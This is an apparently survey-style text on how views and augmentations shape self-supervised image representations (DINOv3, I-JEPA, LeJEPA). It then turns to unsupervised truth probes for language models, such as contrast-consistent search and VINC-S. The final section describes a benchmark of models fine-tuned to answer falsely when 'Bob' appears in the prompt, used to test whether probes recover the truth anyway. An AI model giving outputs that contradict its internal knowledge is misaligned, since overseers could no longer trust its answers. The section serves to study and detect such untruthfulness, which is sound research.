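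Views that concentrate on single objects can also lose useful information about scenes. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (Geusen and Konukoglu, 2026) trained LeJEPA, a method without negatives, on COCO. Taking all crops from around a labelled object raised ImageNet accuracy from 47.2% to 50.3% but lowered scores on all the paper's other tests, including outlining objects and tracking them through video.

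One alternative keeps the whole scene in view and matches each object separately. A *mask* marks which pixels belong to each object. The method combines the outputs for the image patches inside a mask and matches the result only to the same object in another view. In a shorter training run, this raised ImageNet accuracy from 47.3% to 52.5% and the score for outlining objects from 33.9 to 37.3. The masks can come from people or from a segmentation model.

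But accuracy at recognising a particular object in new surroundings fell from 55.6% to 51.2%. Both views of the object still came from one scene, so the encoder could match them by their shared background. Geusen and Konukoglu removed this cue by pasting objects into other photographs. Combined with a loss that separates the objects within a scene, pasting raised the accuracy to 78.3% and accounted for nearly all of the gain.

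### Matching local regions

Another remedy is to match corresponding parts of the two views, as DenseCL does by applying a contrastive loss to local features. Van Gansbeke and colleagues compared DenseCL with MoCo after long training on COCO. DenseCL was better at outlining objects in street scenes (73.5 against 71.3), about equal at ImageNet classification (49.9% against 49.8%), and worse at following objects through video (61.8 against 63.3).

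They improved results on most tasks by adding crops. Their *multi-crop* version of MoCo matches one large view to several small ones, each covering 5% to 14% of the image. ImageNet accuracy rose from 49.3% to 53.4%, and the Pascal classification score rose from 76.1 to 81.3. They explain that the output for the large view has to match small crops from anywhere in the scene, so it can't depend only on the most distinctive object. Requiring each small crop to overlap the large one added another 0.6 points on ImageNet and 0.8 on Pascal, so pairs with nothing in common may do some harm after all.

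### Current large models

DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 combine DINO's image-level loss on large and small crops with a patch-level loss called iBOT. For the patch-level loss, the student network receives a crop with some patches hidden and predicts the teacher's outputs for those patches. The teacher receives the same crop with nothing hidden. Because each prediction and its target correspond to the same place in the image, this loss doesn't train the student to match different objects, such as a couch and a refrigerator.

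These models also train on carefully selected images. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion images from Instagram, grouped similar ones into clusters, and sampled evenly across the clusters to obtain 1.7 billion, so that common subjects would not crowd out rare ones. They added some existing datasets and images similar to those in existing datasets, and used batches from ImageNet alone for 10% of training. In a shorter run, replacing unselected images with this mixture raised linear accuracy on ImageNet from 84.8% to 87.2% and accuracy on species from 70.1% to 87.0%. They selected images for variety and relevance rather than for showing one object each, and the comparison doesn't show how the number of objects per image affects accuracy. The ImageNet batches do, however, preserve some of the earlier bias toward images of one object.

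*A Data-Centric Revisit of Pre-Trained Vision Models for Robot Learning* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied the type of image more directly in a smaller experiment, training several methods on 241,000 images from each of four sources. DINO and iBOT were the best of the existing methods, but they did much worse at controlling simulated robot arms after training on COCO scenes than on ImageNet. Across models and datasets, success at these tasks correlated at 0.72 with how well the network's attention picked out objects. As in the earlier studies, the type of test mattered, since iBOT trained on scenes did well at outlining the contents of other scenes.

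The patch-level loss doesn't fully protect local information. As Siméoni and colleagues trained their largest model for longer, classification kept improving, but its ability to outline objects declined after about 200,000 steps and eventually fell below its early level. The outputs for individual patches had become more similar to the output for the whole image. To counter this, they introduced *Gram anchoring*:

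$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Gram}} = \big\|X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top\big\|_F^2$$

Each row of $X_S$ is the current model's output for one patch, scaled to length 1, and $X_G$ contains the outputs of an earlier version of the model. The products give the similarity between every pair of patches, and the loss is the total squared difference between the two sets of similarities. The outputs can change as long as the similarities between patches stay the same. Performance on local tasks recovered within 10,000 steps.

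Objects in the same scene are still hard to separate in these models' final outputs. Geusen and Konukoglu grouped the patches of each image by similarity and compared the groups with the true objects, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. DINOv2 scored 0.27 and DINOv3 0.35. Their own model scored 0.42 after training on less than a thousandth as many images, but its ImageNet classification accuracy was only 57.4%, against 79.0% for DINOv3.

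The features still contain information about separate objects, however. A classifier trained to tell whether two patches from objects of the same category belonged to the same object did about as well with DINOv3 (0.87, where guessing gives 0.5) as with Geusen and Konukoglu's model (0.85). *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026) also finds information about objects in several intermediate layers as well as the last. It remains unclear how much of the weakness in the final outputs comes from the training images and how much from image-level agreement itself.

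The patch-level loss also has drawbacks, which depend on model size. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares DINO models trained on ImageNet with and without this loss. The loss improved classification and object detection at every size. In smaller models, however, it made patches harder to match between views, and a model tracking two overlapping dogs was more likely to swap them. In larger models, it improved matching, but a linear decoder recovered less about colour and texture from the last layer. Gram anchoring did not reliably fix both problems. With an earlier DINO model as the anchor, it improved matching in a smaller model, but in a larger one it mainly made colour and texture easier to recover.

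## Agreement without hand-designed augmentations

Researchers have tried to do without hand-designed augmentations by training on many more images, by hiding parts of an image and predicting them, and by pairing things that occur together, such as a photograph and its caption. Each approach works to some extent, but researchers must still choose the crop sizes, the mask shape, the source of the pairs or the training images, and these choices also affect what the views share. Most current image models still use hand-designed augmentations.

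### Crops alone, with more data

Moutakanni and colleagues, in *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, trained DINOv2 with several kinds of view. The original recipe combines crops with flips, colour jitter, greyscale, blur and solarisation, which inverts the brightest pixels. The *shared* version crops each view of an image differently but applies the same other changes to all of them. Another version uses only cropping and resizing.

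Augmentation adds variety to the data and can also reward invariance. The shared version, which applies the same augmentation to both views, has only the first effect. Suppose the training set contains only red squares and blue circles, in equal numbers. Two unaugmented views of a picture then share one bit, because shape and colour always go together. If we draw red or blue at random for each picture and use it in both views, blue squares and red circles also appear, and the views share two bits, one for shape and one for colour. If we draw a colour separately for each view, the same new pictures appear, but the views share only the shape, which rewards invariance to colour.

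With enough images and long enough training, crops alone gave results comparable to the full set of augmentations. With less data or training, the others still helped. The paper concludes that augmentations help mainly by enlarging the dataset, and that invariance to them matters much less.

Even the simplest version uses crops, which are also an augmentation. *Training-free Detection of AI-generated images via Cropping Robustness* (2025) describes random cropping and resizing as enforcing spatial invariance. DINOv2 trains with a patch-level loss as well as agreement between crops, so the result may not carry over to a method such as SimCLR, which has no patch-level loss.

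Somebody also has to select the images in a large dataset. In the joint distribution $p(v_1,v_2)$, the augmentation supplies $A(v\mid x)$ and the dataset supplies $p(x)$, so changing the mix of images changes what training rewards even if the crops stay the same. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues compared ways of selecting images. Sampling evenly across clusters of similar images raised species classification accuracy from 70.1% to 81.3% and the score for retrieving photographs of the same Paris landmark from 63.3 to 85.2, but raised ImageNet accuracy only from 84.8% to 85.4%. Choosing images similar to those in existing datasets raised ImageNet accuracy more, to 86.7%.

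The clusters group photographs that have similar representations in DINOv2, an earlier model trained with augmentations. Some of those augmentations' influence could therefore persist through the choice of images, even if the new model trained on crops alone.

### Masks instead of augmentations

I-JEPA makes its two views by hiding parts of an otherwise unaltered image. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes the following training step:

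1. The program divides the image into small patches and picks four rectangular *target blocks*, which may overlap. Each covers 15% to 20% of the image.
2. It picks a larger block covering 85% to 100% of the image and removes any patches that belong to a target. The remaining patches are the *context*.
3. A context encoder turns the visible patches into vectors.
4. A target encoder, whose weights are a running average of the context encoder's, processes the whole image. The program keeps its outputs for the target blocks.
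5. A small predictor network receives the context vectors and the positions of the patches in one target block, and predicts the target encoder's outputs for them.

The loss is the squared error, averaged over the $M$ target blocks:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j\in B_i}\big\|\hat{s}_j-s_j\big\|^2$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of patches in block $i$, $s_j$ is the target encoder's output for patch $j$, and $\hat{s}_j$ is the prediction. Like BYOL, the method relies on the asymmetry between the two encoders to prevent collapse.

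*From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes this type of model as predicting in one direction instead of comparing two views symmetrically. The encoder can therefore give a dog's head and its tail different vectors, as long as the predictor can infer one from the other. Training rewards the encoder for keeping information in the context that helps predict the target. Because no augmentation changes the image's colours, that information can include colour and lighting as well as the kind of animal.

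The mask determines how much of the target the context reveals. The researchers trained the same network with four kinds of mask and tested it by linear evaluation with 1% of ImageNet's labels:

| What the model predicts | Average share of patches visible | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four blocks (I-JEPA's mask) | 25% | 54.2 |
| Three quadrants of the image from the fourth | 25% | 15.5 |
| One large block | 40% | 20.2 |
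| Patches scattered at random | 40% | 17.6 |

The first two masks leave the same amount of the image visible, but accuracy differs by almost 39 points between them. In I-JEPA's mask, the visible patches usually come from all over the image, whereas a single quadrant may contain none of the object the model has to predict. When the hidden patches are scattered, the task is probably too easy, because each one has visible neighbours whose colour and texture are enough for a good guess.

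The size of the targets also affects accuracy. When the smallest target covered 7.5% of the image instead of 15%, accuracy fell from 54.2% to 19.2%. Targets of 20% to 30% gave 33.6%. Accuracy therefore rose and then fell as the targets grew, the same pattern Tian and colleagues found with augmentations. Using one target block instead of four reduced accuracy to 9.0%. Accuracy fell to 31.2% when the context block could cover as little as 40% of the image before the targets were removed from it. These accuracies were all measured with ImageNet labels, which Chen and colleagues also used to compare augmentations for SimCLR.

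The targets also have to be representations. Predicting pixels instead lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 40.7% in a larger network, even with longer training. The paper attributes this to the target encoder's ability to leave out irrelevant detail. Giving this encoder the whole image also helps. When it received only the target block, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 56.1%. A representation computed from the block alone can contain only what is inside the block, whereas an encoder given an image of a whole dog can record that a patch of fur belongs to the dog's ear.

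### What masking keeps

Two other methods also avoid hand-designed augmentations. *Data2vec* predicts representations of hidden parts and has worked on images, speech and text. *MAE*, a masked autoencoder, reconstructs the missing pixels. The table compares them with DINO and iBOT, which use augmentations. All five trained on ImageNet, and the figures are linear evaluation accuracies in per cent:

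| Method | ImageNet | Species (iNaturalist) | Counting objects | Judging distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA | 79.3 | 47.6 | 86.7 | 72.4 |
| Data2vec | 77.3 | 28.1 | 85.3 | 71.3 |
| MAE | 77.2 | 32.9 | 90.5 | 72.4 |
| DINO | 80.1 | 55.9 | 86.6 | 53.4 |
| iBOT | 81.0 | 57.3 | 85.7 | 62.8 |

The methods without augmentations are all better at judging distance than the two with augmentations, which are better at recognising species. The distance result looks like over-invariance, because random cropping and resizing changes an object's apparent size, which is a cue to its distance. I-JEPA predicts representations and MAE predicts pixels, yet they have the same score on distance, so the advantage probably comes from leaving out the augmentations. However, the networks differ in size, which makes small differences in score hard to interpret.

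I-JEPA's disadvantage on species shrank with scale. A larger network trained on ImageNet-22k, a bigger and more varied dataset, reached 55.3%, almost the same as DINO's score in the table.

The researchers did use augmentations when they trained the final classifiers. They used random crops and flips for most of the transfer tests, but left out crops for counting and distance because a crop can remove the objects to be counted. The encoder was already frozen, so these augmentations didn't affect its invariances. Still, training a classifier on top of an augmentation-free encoder may require someone to decide which changes leave the correct answer the same.

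Siméoni and colleagues note that later work extended the approach to video. One such model, V-JEPA 2, processes whole clips, whereas the image encoders they compared it with process each frame separately. A video mask can hide parts of the scene over time as well as in space, which gives its designer another choice.

### Pairs that occur together

The two views don't have to come from the same image. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, count video frames, changes of viewpoint, recordings from different sensors and image-caption pairs as views. They expect the two views to share some meaning, which makes one predictable from the other.

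Neighbouring frames of a video share whatever changes slowly. Frames very close in time share nearly everything, while frames far apart may show different scenes, so the time gap acts like the strength of an augmentation. The gap doesn't determine which object the two views show, and Purushwalkam and Gupta needed tracked regions as well as separate frames to improve recognition substantially.

Another option is to pair each input with its nearest neighbours, which requires a measure of distance. Hadsell and colleagues used pixel distance for their handwritten digits, and the network grouped the digits by position. Measuring distance with a trained encoder would give more meaningful neighbours, but the new model would inherit that encoder's invariances.

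Captions depend on what people think is worth mentioning. In the toy pictures, suppose every caption names the shape and a random tenth also name the colour. Each picture contains two bits but shares only 1.1 with its caption, one bit of shape and 0.1 bits of colour. If no caption names the colour, matching pictures to captions gives no reward for encoding it. Even when captions do mention a property, the encoder may not learn it, as Tonmoy's experiments with sound clips and captions showed for emotion.

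Scardecchia makes a similar criticism of training with captions, that text can only approximate the visual and spatial structure of an image. Siméoni and colleagues' tests are consistent with this. They compared DINOv3 with PE-core, a model trained on images and text, and AM-RADIO, which combines the knowledge of several encoders:

| Test | PE-core | DINOv3 | AM-RADIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve small classification datasets, average | 94.5 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
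| Traffic signs | 94.8 | 87.5 | |
| Logos (Logo-2K+) | 93.2 | 86.0 | |
| Oxford landmarks, hard version | 32.7 | 60.7 | 50.7 |
| Works of art | 10.6 | 55.4 | 30.5 |
| Matching old and new views of Amsterdam | 23.1 | 56.5 | 46.7 |

The first three rows give classification scores. The last three measure how well a model finds other images of the same building, artwork or street, on a scale from 0 to 100.

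PE-core is better than DINOv3 at signs and logos, which often contain writing. Siméoni and colleagues explain that learning to associate written characters is harder for DINOv3 because it never trains on image-text pairs. But PE-core is much worse at finding other images of the same building or artwork. A photo may be captioned "a church in Oxford" with no description of the windows that distinguish this church from another.

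The models also differ in their training data and architecture, so captions may not explain the whole gap. AIMv2, another model that Siméoni and colleagues class as trained with text, scored 29.5 on works of art, nearly three times PE-core's score. And DINOv3 improved on DINOv2's logo accuracy by 33 points without captions, so models can also learn about logos without text.

### Keeping what only one view contains

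The information that an image $v_1$ and its caption $v_2$ together provide about a later task $T$ has three parts:

$$I(v_1,v_2;T)=\underbrace{I(v_1;T)-I(v_1;T\mid v_2)}_{\text{shared}}+\underbrace{I(v_1;T\mid v_2)}_{\text{only in the image}}+\underbrace{I(v_2;T\mid v_1)}_{\text{only in the caption}}$$

(The shared part can be negative when the two views are useful only in combination.) Agreement between image and caption does not directly reward keeping the second and third parts, so training needs another objective to keep them, such as Wang and colleagues' reconstruction of each view. However, reconstruction also preserves details that no task needs.

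As Siméoni and colleagues describe it, AM-RADIO trains a single network to learn from CLIP, which was trained on captions, SAM, which was trained on labelled object outlines, and DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. DINOv2 can supply visual information that captions leave out. The combined model was close to PE-core on the classification average and beat it by 18 to 24 points on the other tests the table reports for both. It scored lower than DINOv3 on all of those other tests, and even DINOv2 scored higher, with 44.6 against 30.5 on works of art. So AM-RADIO recovers a good deal of what captions omit, but not everything DINOv2 learned.

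This still depends on the choice of views, because the second source of training is a model trained to match augmented crops. Matching two crops of the same photograph would also preserve details that the caption omits, but only if the augmentations leave those details intact.

### What current systems use

DINOv3 trains on two large and eight small crops of each image, and masks between 10% and 50% of the patches in some of the student's large crops. *Growing to See* (2026), which follows DINOv3's public recipe for training on ImageNet, also lists colour jitter, greyscale, blur, solarisation and horizontal flips. Apart from the masking, these are essentially the augmentations that the original DINO used.

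LeJEPA removes other parts of the usual method, namely the negatives, the teacher network and the separate predictor. Its loss combines the distance between the views' outputs with a spread term called *SIGReg*, and one number sets the balance between the two. SIGReg projects the outputs onto many random directions and penalises any difference between the distribution along each direction and a standard bell curve.

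The heuristics that Balestriero and LeCun remove in LeJEPA are those that prevent collapse, and the method still uses augmentations. Most of their experiments use two large and six small crops of each image. The LeJEPA example in Lightly, a software library for self-supervised learning, uses DINO's augmentations, which Lightly's developers describe as matching the paper's setup. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that the prediction task relies on prior knowledge of the data, but consider it "relatively intuitive" to choose views that share the relevant information.

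The theory behind LeJEPA explains how to arrange features whose usefulness nobody knows in advance. Suppose that a later task depends on a feature whose variance in the representation is $v$. A linear classifier with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights then underestimates the weight it needs by a fraction

$$\frac{\lambda}{v+\lambda}$$

In the toy example where the encoder outputs $\pm0.9$ for shape and $\pm0.4$ for colour, the variances are 0.81 and 0.16. With $\lambda=0.1$, the shortfall is 11% for shape and 38% for colour. Giving both features the average variance would make it 17% for each. Equal variances therefore help a user who turns out to need colour more than they hurt one who needs shape. But the proof compares representations that contain the same features. If the augmentations randomise colour completely, there may be no colour feature to rescale.

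Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute the theory. They found that LeJEPA's outputs do not reach the intended distribution, and argue that matching the views conflicts with that distribution. With a weaker condition on the outputs, they reached the same ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. Their objection concerns the spread term and does not affect the choice of views.

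That choice has a large effect. With four views per image, LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy was 53.1% when one view was a large crop and 72.3% when two were. With ten views, it was 69.0% and 74.1%. LeJEPA's training loss can help choose some other settings, because its rank correlation with accuracy was about 0.85 across different learning rates, training lengths and weightings of its two terms. But it would be a poor way to choose augmentations. Two identical views always match perfectly, so picking the views with the lowest loss would favour those from which the encoder learns least.

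Balestriero and LeCun also trained LeJEPA on 11,000 images of galaxies without changing the method. It classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, which had been trained on far more photographs of other things. Augmentations developed for everyday photographs can therefore work in a very different field. The experiment doesn't show that they are the best choice for galaxies, and training on the right kind of image may matter more than the choice of augmentations.

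Systems for microscopy adapt the recipe more deliberately:

- *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) uses crops, mirroring, changes of brightness and contrast, and solarisation, but applies blur to only 1% of views. When the researchers later trained the model with labels to outline cells, strong augmentations lowered its performance, so they used only slight changes of brightness and inverted images.
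- *HERO* (2026), an encoder for images of tumour tissue, adds Gram anchoring late in training. The student sees crops with altered colours, while the earlier model that serves as its anchor sees the same crops at higher resolution in their original colours. The student thus learns to preserve the similarities between patches that were visible before the colour change.

*A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) still uses colour augmentation for the invariance itself, citing robustness to lighting and colour shifts. The changes are mild, with saturation varying by at most 20% and hue by at most 0.03 in either direction.

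### Invariance or more data

The claim that augmentations mainly supply more data explains why DINOv2 can learn well from crops alone when it has enough images. But Chen and colleagues found that stronger colour distortion helped SimCLR and not a supervised network. The histogram account explains this result better, because both networks should have gained if variety were the main benefit.

The amount of data doesn't explain I-JEPA's results either. I-JEPA trained on ImageNet alone, without colour augmentation, and reached 79.3% on ImageNet. LeJEPA trained on the same images with augmentations and reached 79% with a network of the same type. A well-chosen mask therefore seems able to replace colour invariance as a way of making the training task useful.

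Results on eight other datasets were mixed, although Balestriero and LeCun write that LeJEPA consistently outperforms I-JEPA. With all the labels, LeJEPA averaged 79.5% and I-JEPA 78.5%, but with one labelled example per category, I-JEPA averaged 30.2% and LeJEPA 29.6%. An improved version of I-JEPA averaged higher than LeJEPA in both settings. I-JEPA's network was about twice as large and trained for three times as long, so LeJEPA compares better on efficiency.

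LeJEPA also did better on flowers, by 91.2% to 86.5%, even though colour matters for that task and colour distortion had hurt SimSiam on it. Avoiding an augmentation that removes colour is evidently not enough to make an encoder good at tasks that need colour. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues' encoder learned hardly more about rotation when both views were rotated by the same angle than when the angles differed.

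Colour invariance improves some methods and is unnecessary in others. Even when object recognition doesn't need it, it can affect what else the representation is good for, so these results don't show that invariance is irrelevant. The evidence is also much more about colour and blur than about cropping. DINOv2 trained without colour changes still learns from crops. I-JEPA uses no crops but depends heavily on its mask, and changing the mask's shape lowered its score by more than 30 points.

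## Which transformations a truth probe should respect

A language model trained to predict human text may repeat a common misconception even if its internal state distinguishes the misconception from the truth. A *truth probe* is a small classifier that tries to read this distinction from the model's *activations*, the vectors of numbers its layers compute as it processes text. Researchers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, but people can't label statements they can't check. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore searches for truth using its logical properties, such as the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

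Choosing which logical conditions to impose is much like choosing augmentations for images. One difference is that the language model is already trained and stays fixed, so a badly chosen condition can't erase anything from the model's activations. It can still lead the probe to the wrong feature.

### Contrast-consistent search

The method of Burns and colleagues, *contrast-consistent search* or CCS, has four steps:

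1. Complete each yes-or-no question with both answers, giving a text $x^+$ ("Are cats mammals? Yes") and a text $x^-$ ("Are cats mammals? No"). Together they form a *contrast pair*.
2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each normalised activation into a number $p$ between 0 and 1.

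The probe sees no labels. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term rewards *negation consistency*, meaning that the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. A probe that always outputs 0 would satisfy the second term but not the first.

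The two outputs should match for a positive pair of images, but a truth probe's outputs for its two texts should be opposite. If the probe uses a feature that is the same in both texts, such as the topic of the question, it gives both the same value $q$. Its loss is $(2q-1)^2+q^2$, which is at least 0.2. A feature that flips between the texts can bring the loss to zero.

The most obvious feature that flips is the last word. A probe that outputs 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" has zero loss but doesn't detect which answer is true. The normalisation in step 3 removes this shortcut, but it can also remove the truth signal. Suppose the activations have a truth direction with value $+1$ for true texts and $-1$ for false ones, and "Yes" is correct for a fraction $r$ of the questions. After normalisation, the variance along this direction is $4r(1-r)$. It is 1 when half the correct answers are "Yes",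 0.36 when 90% are, and 0 when all are. Burns and colleagues balanced the answers in their datasets. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that this balancing makes the method less unsupervised than it looks, and shows that CCS can fail without it.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. This table leaves out one model that had already trained on most of the datasets:

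| Method | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers, calibrated | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Classifier trained with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

Calibration adjusts the model's answers so that it gives each of the two answers half the time. CCS does better than the model's own answers and depends less on the wording of the prompt, but it still does much worse than a classifier trained with labels.

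In another test, they put several absurdly wrong answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model seems to retain knowledge even when its output is false, though the unfamiliar prompt may have confused it rather than led it to imitate falsehoods, since a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. CCS also lost its advantage in the part of the network nearer the output, where its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

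### How much the pairs contribute

A simpler method uses the same contrast pairs without the CCS loss. It subtracts the normalised activation of $x^-$ from that of $x^+$ and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. Burns and colleagues called this *contrastive representation clustering*, or CRC. It reached 70.1%, 1.1 points below CCS, so most of the performance comes from the contrast pairs. The two texts in a pair differ almost entirely in their last word and in which of them is true. Normalisation removes the last word's average effect, and much of the remaining difference relates to truth.

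Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) came to the same conclusion in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*. They showed that CCS's prediction depends only on the difference between the two activations, and that several other losses work as well. Averaged over five datasets, CCS reached 71.1% accuracy, the top principal component reached 73.1%, and randomly chosen directions averaged 63.9%. One of their losses reached 75.6%, but they used labels to choose its one setting.

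They also advise against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On one set of questions, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder gave much more confident outputs than a probe on its decoder, but the encoder probe was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe.

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed the terms of the CCS loss one at a time to see what each does. On five datasets where CCS works well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%.

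Their explanation is that two probabilities can nearly sum to one simply because the activations hardly vary along the probe's direction, so the probe outputs about 0.5 for both texts. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with high variance instead. This helps when truth is prominent in the activations but hurts when something else is more prominent. Xue and colleagues' smallest-norm encoders were similarly biased towards the features that vary most.

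Schouten and Bloem propose measuring consistency relative to variance. The sum of the two texts' values along a direction should be close to zero relative to how much those values vary. This version has an exact solution, so unlike CCS it doesn't depend on random starting weights. Its accuracy is similar to that of CCS, which was 99% on the locations of cities but only 54% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

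### Flipping, staying put and obeying a relation

Truth should respond predictably to many changes besides swapping "Yes" and "No". These changes make three kinds of demand on a probe.

Negating a statement should flip the probe's output from $p$ to $1-p$, which is a simple case of equivariance. This requirement rules out features that the statement and its negation share, such as the topic, the length of the question or the sentiment of a review. It doesn't rule out other features that flip, and any yes-or-no property of a question can be turned into such a feature.

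Requiring the two probabilities to sum to one is a mistake if the texts aren't negations of each other. Burns and colleagues require only that the two answers be mutually exclusive, but the probabilities should sum to one only if one of the answers must also be true. A film review, for example, may be neither positive nor negative. An accurate probe then outputs 0 for both answers and gets a loss of 1, five times the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for everything. Negation can also be ambiguous. "All the guests have not arrived" may mean that none have or that some are missing.

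**The output must stay the same.** Paraphrasing a statement, changing the prompt template or reordering the possible answers should leave $p$ unchanged. This is ordinary invariance, and it rules out features of the wording or layout, such as whether the prompt is formal or whether an answer comes last in the list.

A transformation can change the label it was meant to preserve, as when a crop cuts out a tumour. If "some doctors recommend it" becomes "doctors recommend it", the truth may change, and requiring equal outputs would then penalise a correct probe. Reordering answers can change what "both of the above" refers to. A new template can also change the question, for instance to one about what a particular person thinks.

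**The outputs must obey a relation.** Some conditions connect several statements. If $A$ implies $B$, then $p(A)\le p(B)$, and for any two statements

$$p(A)+p(B)-1\;\le\;p(A\text{ and }B)\;\le\;\min\{p(A),\,p(B)\}$$

These conditions rule out a probe that measures how plausible a text sounds, because a detailed story can sound more plausible than either half of it but can't be more probable.

Conjunctions can also rule out a probe that has true and false reversed. Negation consistency can't do this, since $1-p$ satisfies it whenever $p$ does. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy on the test set, but they also describe a way to do without labels. Joining a true statement and a false one with "and" gives a false statement. A reversed probe outputs 0 for the true statement, 1 for the false one and 1 for the combination, which breaks the upper bound because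 a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctions to make CCS fully unsupervised in *Surely You’re Lying, Mr. Model*.

The method works only if the language model can evaluate conjunctions. Ordinary language also doesn't always follow the rules of formal logic. "She took the medicine and fell ill" suggests an order and perhaps a cause, so it can mislead even if both halves are true. Implications such as "if it's a bird, it can fly" often have exceptions too. When the model is uncertain, the inequalities constrain the probabilities only loosely. If $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ are both 0.5, $p(A \text{ and } B)$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5.

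### Paraphrase as data augmentation

Researchers at EleutherAI, an AI research group, combined negation consistency and paraphrase invariance in a method called *VINC-S*. They describe paraphrases as data augmentation, which should change a statement's wording but not its truth.

They start from CRC. For a unit vector $w$, the projections of the two texts onto $w$ are two random numbers $a$ and $b$, and

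$$\operatorname{Var}(a-b)=\operatorname{Var}(a)+\operatorname{Var}(b)-2\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

The top principal component maximises the left side, so it favours directions along which both texts vary a lot and are negatively correlated. High variance corresponds to the confidence term in CCS, and negative correlation corresponds to the consistency term. This explains why a method with no explicit logical condition comes so close to CCS.

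To add paraphrases, the researchers write $k$ versions of each statement and of its negation. Let $X_i^+$ be the activations for all versions of statement $i$, $X_i^-$ those for its negation, and $\bar X^+$ and $\bar X^-$ the averages over versions for all $n$ statements. Three matrices then represent the three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
A_{\text{var}} &= \operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^+)+\operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^-)\\
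A_{\text{inv}} &= -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[\operatorname{Cov}(X_i^+)+\operatorname{Cov}(X_i^-)\big]\\
A_{\text{neg}} &= -\operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^+,\bar X^-)-\operatorname{Cov}(\bar X^-,\bar X^+)
\end{aligned}$$

The invariance matrix penalises any difference in output between versions of the same statement. If some labels are available, a fourth matrix, $A_{\text{sup}}$, rewards directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one. The probe is the unit vector that maximises

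$$w^\top\big(\alpha A_{\text{var}}+\beta A_{\text{inv}}+\gamma A_{\text{neg}}+\delta A_{\text{sup}}\big)w$$

where the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are zero or more. The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so there is no random start. Setting $\alpha=\gamma$ and the others to zero gives CRC. Using only the labels gives the *difference-in-means* probe, which points from the average false activation to the average true one.

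A small example shows how the terms work. Suppose that a model represents truth, topic and style of wording along three perpendicular directions, each with values of $\pm1$. Half the statements are true, half are about animals, and half the versions of every statement are formal. With all weights equal to one and no labels, the scores are:

| Direction | Variance | Invariance | Negative covariance | Total |
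|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Topic | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Style of wording | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

A different test rules out each wrong direction. Topic stays the same under paraphrase, as truth does, but doesn't flip under negation. Style averages out across the versions. The variance term, like the spread term in VICReg, excludes directions along which nothing varies.

In the same example, bad paraphrases lower the truth direction's invariance score. If one version in ten reverses the truth of its statement, the average variance within a large set of versions is 0.36 each for the statement and its negation, which gives a score of −0.72.

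### The quirky-model benchmark

EleutherAI tested whether such probes find truth when the model's output is false, using a benchmark from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023). Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve tasks, producing 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. For example, Bob thinks a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high, and judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not".

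In the main test, a probe trains on Alice's easiest questions and must then give the correct answers to Bob's hardest ones. This imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers only to easy questions, and the model may be untruthful about the others. Mallen and colleagues measured AUROC, this time for ranking true examples above false ones, and calculated how much of the gap each probe closed between a probe trained on Bob's answers (0.53 on average) and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts (0.87):

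| Probe | Gap closed, trained on Alice's easy questions | Gap closed, trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled classifier on contrast pairs | 75% | |
| Difference in means | 69% | |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| CRC | 54% | 36% |

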